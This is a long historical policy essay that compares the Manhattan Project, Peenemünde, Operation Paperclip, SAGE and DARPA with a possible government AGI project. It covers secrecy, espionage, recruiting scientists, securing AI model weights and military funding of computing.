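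In October a startup showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts, far below the hundreds of watts that commercial machines need. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that mass production is still three to five years away. The light source is also only one part of the machine, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious about China's overall progress.

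### How long a lead lasts

The American lead over the Soviet Union was four years for the atomic bomb and three for the two-stage hydrogen bomb. ASML's lead over China in EUV lithography will be much longer. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and its machines produced the first commercial chips in 2019, so even if China makes working chips in 2030, it will be 11 years behind. China might still get from prototype to working chips in about five years, while ASML took 18 to reach commercial chips, but a first working chip is an easier milestone.

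Part of the difference is that a bomb project has to produce only a few bombs, at any price, while a chip industry needs machines that run reliably every day. Another part is timing. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, before any machine had reached China, whereas Khrushchev cut China off after the Soviet Union had spent years training its people. The controls still have gaps. China's engineers buy parts from older ASML machines secondhand, and former ASML employees supplied the most important knowledge. China also still buys older equipment from ASML and accounted for roughly 16 percent of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters.

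AI models themselves have been much easier to catch up with. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt put China only about half a year behind the United States, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That is one person's estimate, but it fits the older cases, in which rivals acquired ideas faster than they built factories. A government AGI project with better methods alone would probably lead by months. If it also had better chips, it could stay ahead for longer, at least in how many copies of a model it could run.

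## Secrecy and what it costs

The Manhattan Project's strict secrecy hid it from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but did not stop the Soviet Union from copying the bomb. The secrecy also made some of the work slower and more dangerous.

### How Groves protected the project

Compartmentalization means giving people only the secret information they need for their own tasks, which limits how much any one spy or careless talker can reveal. Groves applied it to nearly everyone. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one component among many, which may explain why he was willing to frustrate them.

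Everyone at Los Alamos needed a security clearance, granted after a background check. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes two guarded fences, one around the technical area and one around the whole community, and badges whose color showed where the wearer could go. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and until the fall of 1944 residents could leave only in emergencies. Even so, night patrols picked up about 30 documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

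Outside its own sites, the Manhattan Project relied on press silence and cover stories. In 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. After the July 1945 bomb test lit up the New Mexico sky, the Army announced that an ammunition magazine had exploded.

### The open colloquium

Oppenheimer accepted tight controls at the fence because he wanted free discussion inside it. Scientists could read any document that would help them work more effectively, and they met for a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the meetings covered too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale, and also thought them essential for solving difficult problems. The two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

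Groves did not extend this openness to the other sites. He forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over the policy on April 26, 1943. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, Condon told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back".

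The colloquium probably helped in the summer of 1944, when the laboratory switched to implosion, because people who had heard only about the gun design would have been harder to reassign. But Groves also had reason to worry, since the meetings let a spy in one division learn what all the others were doing.

### Who found out

Germany and Japan apparently learned very little about the American atomic bomb project. In August 1945, captured German physicists, secretly recorded in an English country house, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The secrecy was also effective inside the American government. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became President. But by then Soviet intelligence was receiving reports from inside Los Alamos.

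Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, passed on the most valuable information, which concerned the implosion bomb. Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party. British security officers had seen reports of this but cleared him anyway, and Groves's staff accepted their word.

Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets data on implosion that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had sent. Neither man knew the other was spying. Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18, so investigators had little past to examine. He offered to help the Soviets in October 1944, months after he started work, so no check at hiring could have caught it.

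At least two other people passed on secrets. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, sketched the molds for the bomb's shaped explosives. The Army had assigned him there although he had been in the Young Communist League. George Koval, who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio, reported on the production of polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. Koval was born in Iowa and used his real name, and the Army did not discover that Soviet military intelligence had trained him in Moscow.

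Communist ties were a poor guide to who would spy. Groves personally ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had been party members, and no good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied.

The officials running a secret project may not know for years whether its security has failed. Manhattan Project security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). But Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had decrypted old Soviet cables.

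### Costs inside the project

The clearest example of the danger of secrecy comes from Oak Ridge, and is known mainly from the physicist Richard Feynman's later recollection. Most workers there did not know what they were making. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at causing fission. Enriched uranium dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction with far less material than a bomb requires. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even though the tank holding the solution would not explode like a bomb.

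Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw plant workers moving containers of uranium solution and realized that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the risk, and engineers changed the plant. The workers didn't know the relevant physics, so the error was caught only because an exception to the rules had allowed a physicist to see the plant.

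Secrecy may also have delayed the thermal diffusion plant, since Groves did not know how far the Navy's research on the method had progressed. But advisers had already rejected the method twice, so better communication might not have changed much.

Nobody can say how much compartmentalization delayed the project overall. The best measurements of secrecy's effects come from outside the project, from thousands of private inventions that the government ordered kept secret.

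### Patent secrecy orders

A law of July 1, 1940 let the US Patent Office suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Examiners sent sensitive applications to reviewers from four government agencies. One reviewer's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it. The applicant could not appeal, and after 1941, disclosing the invention could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

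*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the U.S. patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in every 25 patent applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share peaked at between a quarter and a third. Almost all the orders ended on November 30, 1945.

A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead, because reviewers chose the more important inventions. Gross instead used the common end date. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only months. In simplified form, the calculation is:

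effect of longer secrecy = (secret − ordinary, filed in 1940) − (secret − ordinary, filed in 1945)

Each term is the likelihood that later patents cited a given patent as related earlier work, and each comparison is between patents in the same field and year. If reviewers favored important inventions equally in both years, that bias cancels out.

Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such effect for OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers. The gap appeared mainly in citing patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. This suggests that secrecy reduced follow-on invention for a few years but that the ideas were not lost.

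Companies were more likely to stop patenting in a field if many of their applications in it had been ordered secret. The effect lasted through 1960 and was strongest for small companies and those without OSRD contracts. These companies may have cut back their research or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely cut back research, because large companies, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, reacted less.

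To test whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched DuPont's catalogs for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. The catalogs included about 10 percent of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. DuPont is only one company, and rivals may have sold similar products.

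The orders did keep information out of print. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after 1945. But this does not show that spies failed to learn about the inventions. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's own patents, most of which stayed secret for much longer.

### Protecting AI models

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

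More than two years later, the leading companies are still around the middle of the scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in August Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no frontier developer could stop them.

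A group of security engineers, some of them from AI companies, is trying to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, described in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer's network would have no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights would sit in a smaller isolated area whose outgoing link is physically too slow to copy them quickly. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. Current AI chips do not meet the draft's requirements, and companies may be unable to vet employees well enough without government help.

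Know-how is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone may be able to explain such a method in a short conversation, so a slow network connection would not prevent a leak. Their main remedy is compartmentalization. At the highest security level, they would bar researchers from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, ban remote work, restrict travel and possibly house staff on site. These rules are stricter than those at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk to each other. The experts they consulted disagreed over whether the protection would be worth the lost productivity.

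Recent incidents have exploited easier routes than stealing weights:

- **Copying through questions.** In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The targets included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).
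- **Insiders.** A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an access key and used its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to one of its most capable models for about two weeks and took no weights. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.
- **Suppliers' software.** Security testers got into Anthropic's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls this the scariest hack of that period. Messages between researchers are also a likely place to find know-how.

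None of these cases involved stolen weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because a competent state thief would try to leave no trace. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are now hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

### Would a secret AGI project be safer?

A government project could use security clearances, guarded sites and classified warnings about foreign spies. It could also refuse to sell access to its models, which would largely prevent outsiders from distilling them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, wants the government more involved in company security. Rosen thinks companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The government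 could provide this help without taking over the companies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach that level.

The Manhattan Project had clearances and guarded sites, but Klaus Fuchs still passed its most important design to the Soviet Union. That leak is more relevant to an AI project's know-how than to its model weights, because a person can memorize an idea but not a weights file. A state project would therefore probably protect its weights better than companies do now, but its methods might still leak.

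Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. At Oak Ridge, someone from another site noticed a danger that the people in charge had missed. Outside testers can do the same for AI, but companies already limit them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what testers publish because they worried about trade secrets. In a classified project, a tester who published a warning could go to prison.

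The risk of abuse is greater still. Groves's secrecy hid a weapon that the government meant to use on foreign enemies, but an AGI system would also be useful against political opponents at home. A few officials could learn what the system can do and start using it this way before most of Congress knew it existed.

A government could keep its AI models' weights and dangerous methods secret while publishing what the models can do, how they performed in safety tests and who may use them. This would give rivals some information about its progress, but much less than the weights would. The government could also clear independent inspectors to examine the secret material. Inspectors would probably be better at catching accidents than abuses of power, because the government they were checking could revoke their clearances.

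## Recruiting and holding scientists

Secrecy makes hiring harder. When Robert Oppenheimer was staffing Los Alamos in early 1943, he could not tell most people what the work was, where they would live or how long the job would last. Many of the scientists he wanted were already doing war research under OSRD contracts.

### How Los Alamos found its people

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer's first staff members had already worked with him on related problems at the University of California. He spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit others. He could tell scientists enough for them to see why the project mattered, and the challenge fascinated many of them. But technicians and clerks had to accept a job without knowing what it was or where they would be working.

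Scientists hesitated to join Los Alamos. In Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, Oppenheimer recalls that many disliked the idea of "disappearing into the desert for an indeterminate period". General Groves's plan to make them Army officers made them more reluctant, since most scientists on defense projects worked for universities, as *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* points out. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at MIT's radar laboratory, thought a military laboratory would be bad for research. James Conant and Groves then promised in writing that Los Alamos would stay civilian through 1943. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos* reports that Bacher joined but said he would resign the moment the Army militarized the laboratory. Rabi became a consultant and did not move there.

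Married scientists could bring their families, which the Science History Institute considers key to recruitment. But housing was scarce, and anyone hired from outside needed a place to live. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Supporting working women*, Groves therefore wanted the scientists' wives to take jobs at the laboratory.

Younger men also needed protection from the draft. The OSRD asked local draft boards for deferments, but some boards suspected the scientists of avoiding military service, and a general request did not persuade them. To keep its staff, the OSRD had to reveal a little about its secret work. *The Draft and the Bomb* (2012) describes one letter that called a man a "cyclotron engineer" and said his laboratory in Chicago was working on one of the OSRD's most important projects.

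Fear of Germany was a powerful motive. Physicists in Berlin had detected fission at the end of 1938, and *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (Neufeld, 2020) says fear of German technology led directly to the Allied bomb project. Several leading scientists at Los Alamos, including Hans Bethe from Germany and Enrico Fermi from Italy, had left Europe because of fascism.

Britain also sent scientists to Los Alamos from December 1943, because too many of its physicists and factories were tied up in other war work for it to build its own bomb plants. The Manhattan District's history counts 19 specialists, whom the laboratory spread across nearly all its divisions. The laboratory's nuclear physicists knew little about how fluids move. Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British consultant, showed them that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them becomes unstable, which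 affected the design of the implosion bomb.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped to Britain from occupied Denmark, found many of his former students at Los Alamos. They had been too busy with production problems to study fission itself, and Bohr got them to return to it. The official history also credits him with improving morale and cooperation with the Army. But the British mission, the laboratory's most useful source of extra talent, also brought Klaus Fuchs, who was responsible for its worst leak.

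### The exodus after the war

The official history says Los Alamos had taken people from universities, industry and other war laboratories "with almost ruthless abandon". After Japan surrendered, many of them wanted to go home. The war had raised physicists' reputations, and universities and companies offered them higher salaries. Technical work at the laboratory nearly stopped. Oppenheimer gave up the directorship in October 1945. According to the Manhattan District, all eight wartime leaders of the technical divisions had left by February 8, 1946, less than six months after the surrender.

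The laboratory also had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the Army discharged them. The new director, Norris Bradbury, expected the staff to fall to about a third of its wartime level. The soldiers had lived in barracks, but the civilians who replaced them would need family houses, which were in short supply. A severe water shortage that winter drove more people away. The laboratory offered university-style courses during working hours, which made it easier for staff to leave, and 678 people enrolled.

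A deadline for travel payments helped Bradbury plan. The laboratory had been paying employees' travel costs home whenever they chose to leave. In May 1946 it announced that it would stop doing so on September 1, with some exceptions, so undecided employees had to choose whether to stay. Some former staff also returned as consultants.

The war was probably the strongest reason people had stayed, since so many left once it ended. Their departure does not prove this, because their colleagues were leaving too and outside jobs had become more attractive. The laboratory survived the exodus. Nearly all the new division leaders had long experience there, and Los Alamos supplied the weapons for the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini in the Pacific. It could do this without most of its famous scientists partly because it already had a working design.

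### Peenemünde and the V-2

The German Army also gathered its experts at an isolated site. In 1932 it recruited Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student, from an amateur rocket club in Berlin. It gave him a place to write a doctorate and an Army range for his tests. After Hitler took power, the Army used the police to suppress the amateur clubs, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. This left rocket enthusiasts with few other places to work.

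In 1937 the German army and air force opened a secret rocket center at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, which grew to employ thousands of people. When war began in 1939, the center's military head, Walter Dornberger, relaxed secrecy enough to bring in university institutes. The V-2 made its first successful flight on October 3, 1942.

Peenemünde's leaders also appealed to fear of a rival. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, describes how Dornberger sought more resources by claiming that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had intensive long-range rocket programs. Dornberger had no evidence of a large American program. The Allies also overestimated the German bomb project, but they at least knew that German scientists had discovered fission.

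The center's technical success did Germany little military good. The V-2 was so inaccurate that crews could aim it only at a large urban area. Neufeld writes that it cost at least ten times as much to make as the V-1, a simpler flying bomb, and Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s compared with 22,000 V-1s. Weapons and Warfare repeats an estimate from an American wartime survey that producing both weapons in 1944 and 1945 cost as much as 24,000 fighter aircraft. Germany was then making 36,000 aircraft a year.

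Concentration camp prisoners built many of the missiles. After British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered production underground, and the SS sent prisoners to enlarge tunnels near Nordhausen for a factory called Mittelwerk. At first the prisoners slept in the tunnels, amid dust from constant blasting, with little food and half-barrels for toilets. By the end of the winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 sick or dying prisoners to their deaths in other camps, according to Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*. He attributes at least 10,000 deaths to the V-2 program at Mittelwerk and its camps alone. Nobody has properly counted the deaths elsewhere, which he thinks could add up to another 10,000.

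The rocket program's leaders and the Armaments Ministry had chosen to use camp labor, so the SS did not simply impose it on the engineers. In *Engineering Consent*, Petersen (2005) argues that only a fraction of Peenemünde's specialists were committed Nazis. Ambition, military pressure, fear and the center's group culture also kept them working there. They came to believe that Germany's survival depended on them and that other people's concerns mattered much less. Los Alamos also had an isolated staff with a strong sense of mission, which suggests that the conditions that hold a team together do little to ensure that its work is humane.

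### Operation Paperclip and the Soviet deportations

The Allies began hunting for German technology before the war ended. Groves had already created the Alsos mission to look for a German atomic bomb, and other American teams copied it, according to *Overcast, Paperclip, Osoaviakhim* (2004). In July 1945 the US military set up Project Overcast to bring specialists to America. It renamed the project Paperclip in March 1946, after protests against employing former enemies, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* explains.

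The United States used Paperclip to gain the specialists' knowledge and to keep them away from the Soviet Union. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, counts 642 arrivals under Paperclip and related programs by the end of 1952. By the 1960s at least 1,000 had come. Only about a fifth belonged to von Braun's group, which later worked on the Saturn rockets.

Officials investigated applicants' political pasts, but membership in the Nazi Party did not disqualify anyone. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, left Germany before a denazification court had decided his case, and the court dropped it because he was absent. Like many others, he entered the United States without a valid visa. The Army later took him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls so that he could re-enter legally. Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that the Defense Department hid damaging records, including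 those on von Braun's connection to the Mittelwerk camp. Most of this information stayed hidden until the Justice Department began investigating in the 1980s.

Paperclip helped replace the American physicists who had left government laboratories after the war. Of the first 16 Paperclip specialists at the Army's laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, 11 were still there about twenty years later. Ziegler became the laboratories' chief scientist and worked on solar cells for satellites. American government pay was far above German pay, which helped recruitment, but American companies paid even more. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, left Fort Monmouth for industry in 1952 and later patented a method that was important for making integrated circuits.

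In October 1946, the Soviet Union forcibly deported specialists from Germany to work in its defense programs, in an operation called Osoaviakhim. Neufeld thinks V-2 technology brought long-range missiles and space rockets forward by as much as a decade in both the Soviet Union and the United States, although he notes that both countries already had their own rocket groups.

Paperclip probably advanced American rocketry by a decade at most. Having the most famous Germans was not decisive, since the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957 even though the United States had von Braun. Paperclip's benefits outside rocketry are easier to trace to particular people, although others might have made some of the same inventions a little later. The loss of scientists also hurt Germany. In 1947 the physicist Werner Kliefoth wrote that Germany could rebuild dismantled factories but could not replace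 lost scientists.

### When security policy drives people away

While the United States was overlooking Nazi Party membership, it was driving out people it suspected of being Communists. *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer* (Krige, 2018) describes the career of Qian Xuesen, who came from China in the 1930s, earned a doctorate at Caltech and helped develop its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At the end of the war he went to Europe to assess German rockets for the United States.

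In 1950 American officials revoked Qian's security clearance over alleged Communist ties. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and later led China's missile program. China also received Soviet missiles and training, so it is hard to say how much time Qian saved it. But whether or not he was a security risk, the United States gained nothing obvious from the way it treated him, and it lost one of its best rocket engineers to a rival.

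Oppenheimer's case did less direct damage. After a hearing in April and May 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, partly because of associations that Groves had known about when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943. Oppenheimer stayed in the United States but could no longer advise the government on secret work. The hearing may have discouraged other scientists from taking government jobs, though nobody has measured this.

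That same year Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed there was a large spy ring at Fort Monmouth, where many Paperclip specialists worked. Hagmann writes that from 1955 foreign recruits also had to take lie detector tests. The tests missed a more serious problem, William Whalen, who had once directed the agency that ran Paperclip. In 1967 an American court sent him to prison for passing military secrets to the Soviets.

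### AI researchers and a state project

A government would struggle to match the pay of today's leading AI researchers. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), an essay by someone who worked at a leading AI company, says Meta has offered packages worth tens of millions of dollars. The standard US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, and a $24 million package spread over four years would pay 30 times that. Some researchers are already so rich that they care more about the mission and their colleagues than about extra money, as many scientists did in 1943. But they disagree about what the mission should be, and there is no world war to unite them.

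Clearances would exclude other scientists because they normally require US citizenship. According to the essay, a meaningful share of researchers at the leading companies are on visas or hold dual citizenship. Los Alamos relied heavily on scientists born abroad, and a citizens-only rule would have kept out the British mission. The government could grant exemptions or speed up visas, but researchers who felt insecure might go to another country.

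The essay also argues that a government could seize an AI company and soon find that it had little of value. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use emergency production powers to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The essay imagines that conflict escalating:

1. The government forces the company to remove restrictions from a model.
2. Employees work less hard, and three or four senior researchers leave.
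3. Their teams have to reorganize, investors lose confidence, and the government offers financial help in return for more control.
4. Secret work divides the staff, more people leave, and the company falls behind its competitors.

California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can easily leave. A seized company would keep its computers and model weights, but much of the knowledge of how to improve the models exists only in researchers' heads.

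Los Alamos kept working after losing its leaders, which counts against this argument, but it had no foreign competitor with a bomb in 1946, whereas an AI model can fall behind within months. The scenario also assumes that researchers can move to another American company, which would be harder if the government took over all the companies. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and the essay concedes that a company with 15 executives and largely automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people.

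A government could avoid much of the problem by contracting with the companies and leaving their staff where they are, as the OSRD did. Researchers would keep their colleagues, homes and salaries, and those without clearances could continue with unclassified work. The Anthropic dispute, which began over the terms of a government contract, shows the weakness of this approach. People who object to how the government uses their work may leave even if their employer stays the same. Written limits on use, agreed before the work starts, might persuade some of them to stay. Bacher came to Los Alamos after a written promise about military control, but made clear that he would leave if the Army broke it.

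## Military funding of computing and DARPA's program managers

A government can speed up a technology by buying the first machines, before there is much of a commercial market, or by paying outside researchers to pursue ideas that companies would not fund. The US military did both with computing. Neither approach requires a government to run a project or take researchers away from their employers.

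### From ENIAC to SAGE

The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania about half a million dollars to build ENIAC, the first American digital electronic computer. (Britain's Colossus was older but secret.) ENIAC's first job, in late 1945, was a calculation for a hydrogen bomb.

The next big military computer started as part of a flight simulator project. In 1944 the Navy wanted one simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and Jay Forrester at MIT took charge of its computer. By 1946 he was designing Whirlwind, a general-purpose digital computer that could respond to events as they happened. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the budget grew as the project became more ambitious. Forrester had planned a two-year program costing $875,000, but he raised the estimate to $1.9 million in March 1946 and almost $3 million by 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind was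 taking nearly 65 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. The Office later planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding by more than three-quarters.

The Air Force rescued Whirlwind. The Soviet bomb had made air defense urgent, and George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force, realized that the computer could process radar reports of incoming bombers. As with the Navy's work on thermal diffusion, a second government sponsor sustained a project that the first-choice sponsor would have dropped or underfunded.

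Whirlwind's weak point was its memory, which used expensive and unreliable tubes. Forrester's group replaced them with magnetic cores, tiny rings that each store one bit. The Navy and Air Force spent $17.4 million on Whirlwind in all, about 20 times the first estimate, which was for a different machine. Core memory was the standard for computers until 1973, and MIT earned $25 million in royalties on sales outside the government.

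MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to turn Whirlwind into an air-defense network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). SAGE automated the work that Britain's filter rooms had done by hand. Each center took in data from more than 100 sources and displayed aircraft on screens for operators, who decided how to respond. Every center had two IBM computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. The Air Force opened 23 centers between 1958 and 1963, at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. SAGE worked, but it was out of date by the time it was complete, because the main Soviet threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

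### What the suppliers learned

SAGE was worth more to the computer industry than to air defense. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned over $500 million, with 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak. IBM then used SAGE technology in SABRE, an airline reservation system. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation and said the company was based entirely on Whirlwind's technology.

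Knowledge also spread when people changed jobs. RAND wrote much of the SAGE software and spun off a nonprofit company to finish it. By 1963 the company had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. A secret project would have tried to keep them, but the company made no effort to match outside salary offers because it saw itself partly as a university for programmers.

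The nuclear weapons laboratories were also useful customers. IBM built its 701 computer partly because it had assurances that Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy one. In 1955 Livermore pushed companies to switch from vacuum tubes to transistors by requiring bidders to use transistors in a supercomputer it ordered.

In the 1960s, the Minuteman II missile and Apollo guidance computer programs were the first large customers for integrated circuits, or microchips, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. Weight and reliability mattered more to both programs than price. Their orders gave manufacturers enough volume to improve production, and prices fell steeply enough for commercial buyers to become the main customers. Manufacturers were also pursuing commercial buyers, so military and space orders probably explain only part of the fall in prices.

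### Would computing have come as fast anyway?

Drawing on the economist Kenneth Flamm's research, the National Research Council estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of all funding for the computer field before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and 35 percent in 1963.

Those numbers show how much the industry relied on the government, but not what it would have done without that support. IBM built its electronic computing skills internally and had business customers with plenty of data to process. The telephone industry also managed with much less military help. AT&T did most of its research for civilian purposes and installed the first commercial digital transmission system in 1962. But AT&T was a monopoly and, unlike computer companies, could pass its research costs on to its customers.

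The case for government money is stronger for particular kinds of computing. In the 1960s MIT wanted a computer that many people could use at once. IBM would not modify its machines for this, so MIT hired General Electric, and the early results convinced IBM that it had to develop such a system too. IBM also did pioneering work on RISC, a way to make processors faster by simplifying their instructions, but was slow to sell it because it feared hurting its mainframe business. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford developed their own versions with military funding, and new companies brought them to market.

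Without the military, business computing would probably still have arrived, perhaps some years later, but interactive computing might have taken much longer because the dominant company had little reason to develop it quickly.

### How DARPA works

The military money behind RISC and much of interactive computing came from one small agency. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. When the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) compared it with its energy counterpart, DARPA had a budget of about $3 billion a year and nearly 100 program managers. A typical program works like this:

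1. DARPA hires a scientist or engineer, often from a university or company, for three to five years.
2. The new manager talks to researchers and military users, then proposes a program with a specific technical goal.
3. The manager asks for proposals and recommends which to fund. DARPA does not use outside peer review, because it thinks reviewers mark down the most original ideas.
4. The manager often funds several groups with competing approaches and brings them together to compare results.
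5. The manager checks progress against milestones, and can change a project or end it.
6. DARPA eventually stops paying. A military service, a company or another agency has to take over anything that works.

DARPA expects many projects to fail and hopes that a few large successes will make up for them. This extends the logic of parallel approaches from one goal to many. Because program managers serve short terms, none can protect a favorite project for long.

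In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs argues that DARPA's program managers act as brokers rather than choosing winners, which critics of technology policy often say governments do badly. The managers look for ideas that several researchers are reaching independently, give those people small grants, and introduce them to one another and to companies that might use the results. Fuchs studied the agency under Tony Tether, a director in the 2000s whose changes many academics thought had killed it. The recipients and results of the funding had changed a great deal, but managers were still steering technology in the same informal ways.

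### Licklider's office and the ARPANET

In 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, put the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider in charge of a new computing office. The military wanted better systems for commanding its forces. Licklider wanted to let people work with computers directly, instead of handing in a stack of punched cards and waiting for the results, and thought this would eventually help commanders too. Ruina was busy with missile defense and mostly left him alone.

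Licklider gave large, multiyear grants to a few universities. The biggest went to Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 to develop shared computers. Licklider justified it to the military as research on command and control. Approval was quick, since a manager with an idea had to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA. The office also paid for graduate students and held meetings for them, which built up a field that barely existed.

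Each head of the office chose a successor, so the vision lasted longer than any one person's term. The third, Robert Taylor, emphasized networks, and the fourth, Lawrence Roberts, came from Lincoln Laboratory with experience in computer communications. The office hired the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman to build the ARPANET, which linked computers at different sites. The network had 4 nodes in 1970 and 23 a year later. Robert Kahn, who had worked on the ARPANET at the firm, joined ARPA in 1972. He and Vinton Cerf developed the rules that the internet still uses to exchange data between separate networks.

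Licklider's office had several advantages that a new agency could not easily copy. Computers had just become reliable enough for this kind of research. The Office of Naval Research had already given researchers small grants, which helped ARPA find the promising ones. The National Research Council warns against giving ARPA's management too much credit and says the management's main virtue was its light touch.

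### Survivorship bias

Nearly every account of DARPA mentions the ARPANET, but far fewer mention ILLIAC IV, a parallel supercomputer that took a large share of the computing office's budget at the same time and became notorious for delays and overruns. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2023) acknowledges that people study DARPA partly because of its reputation for success. This makes the agency's successes easier to find.

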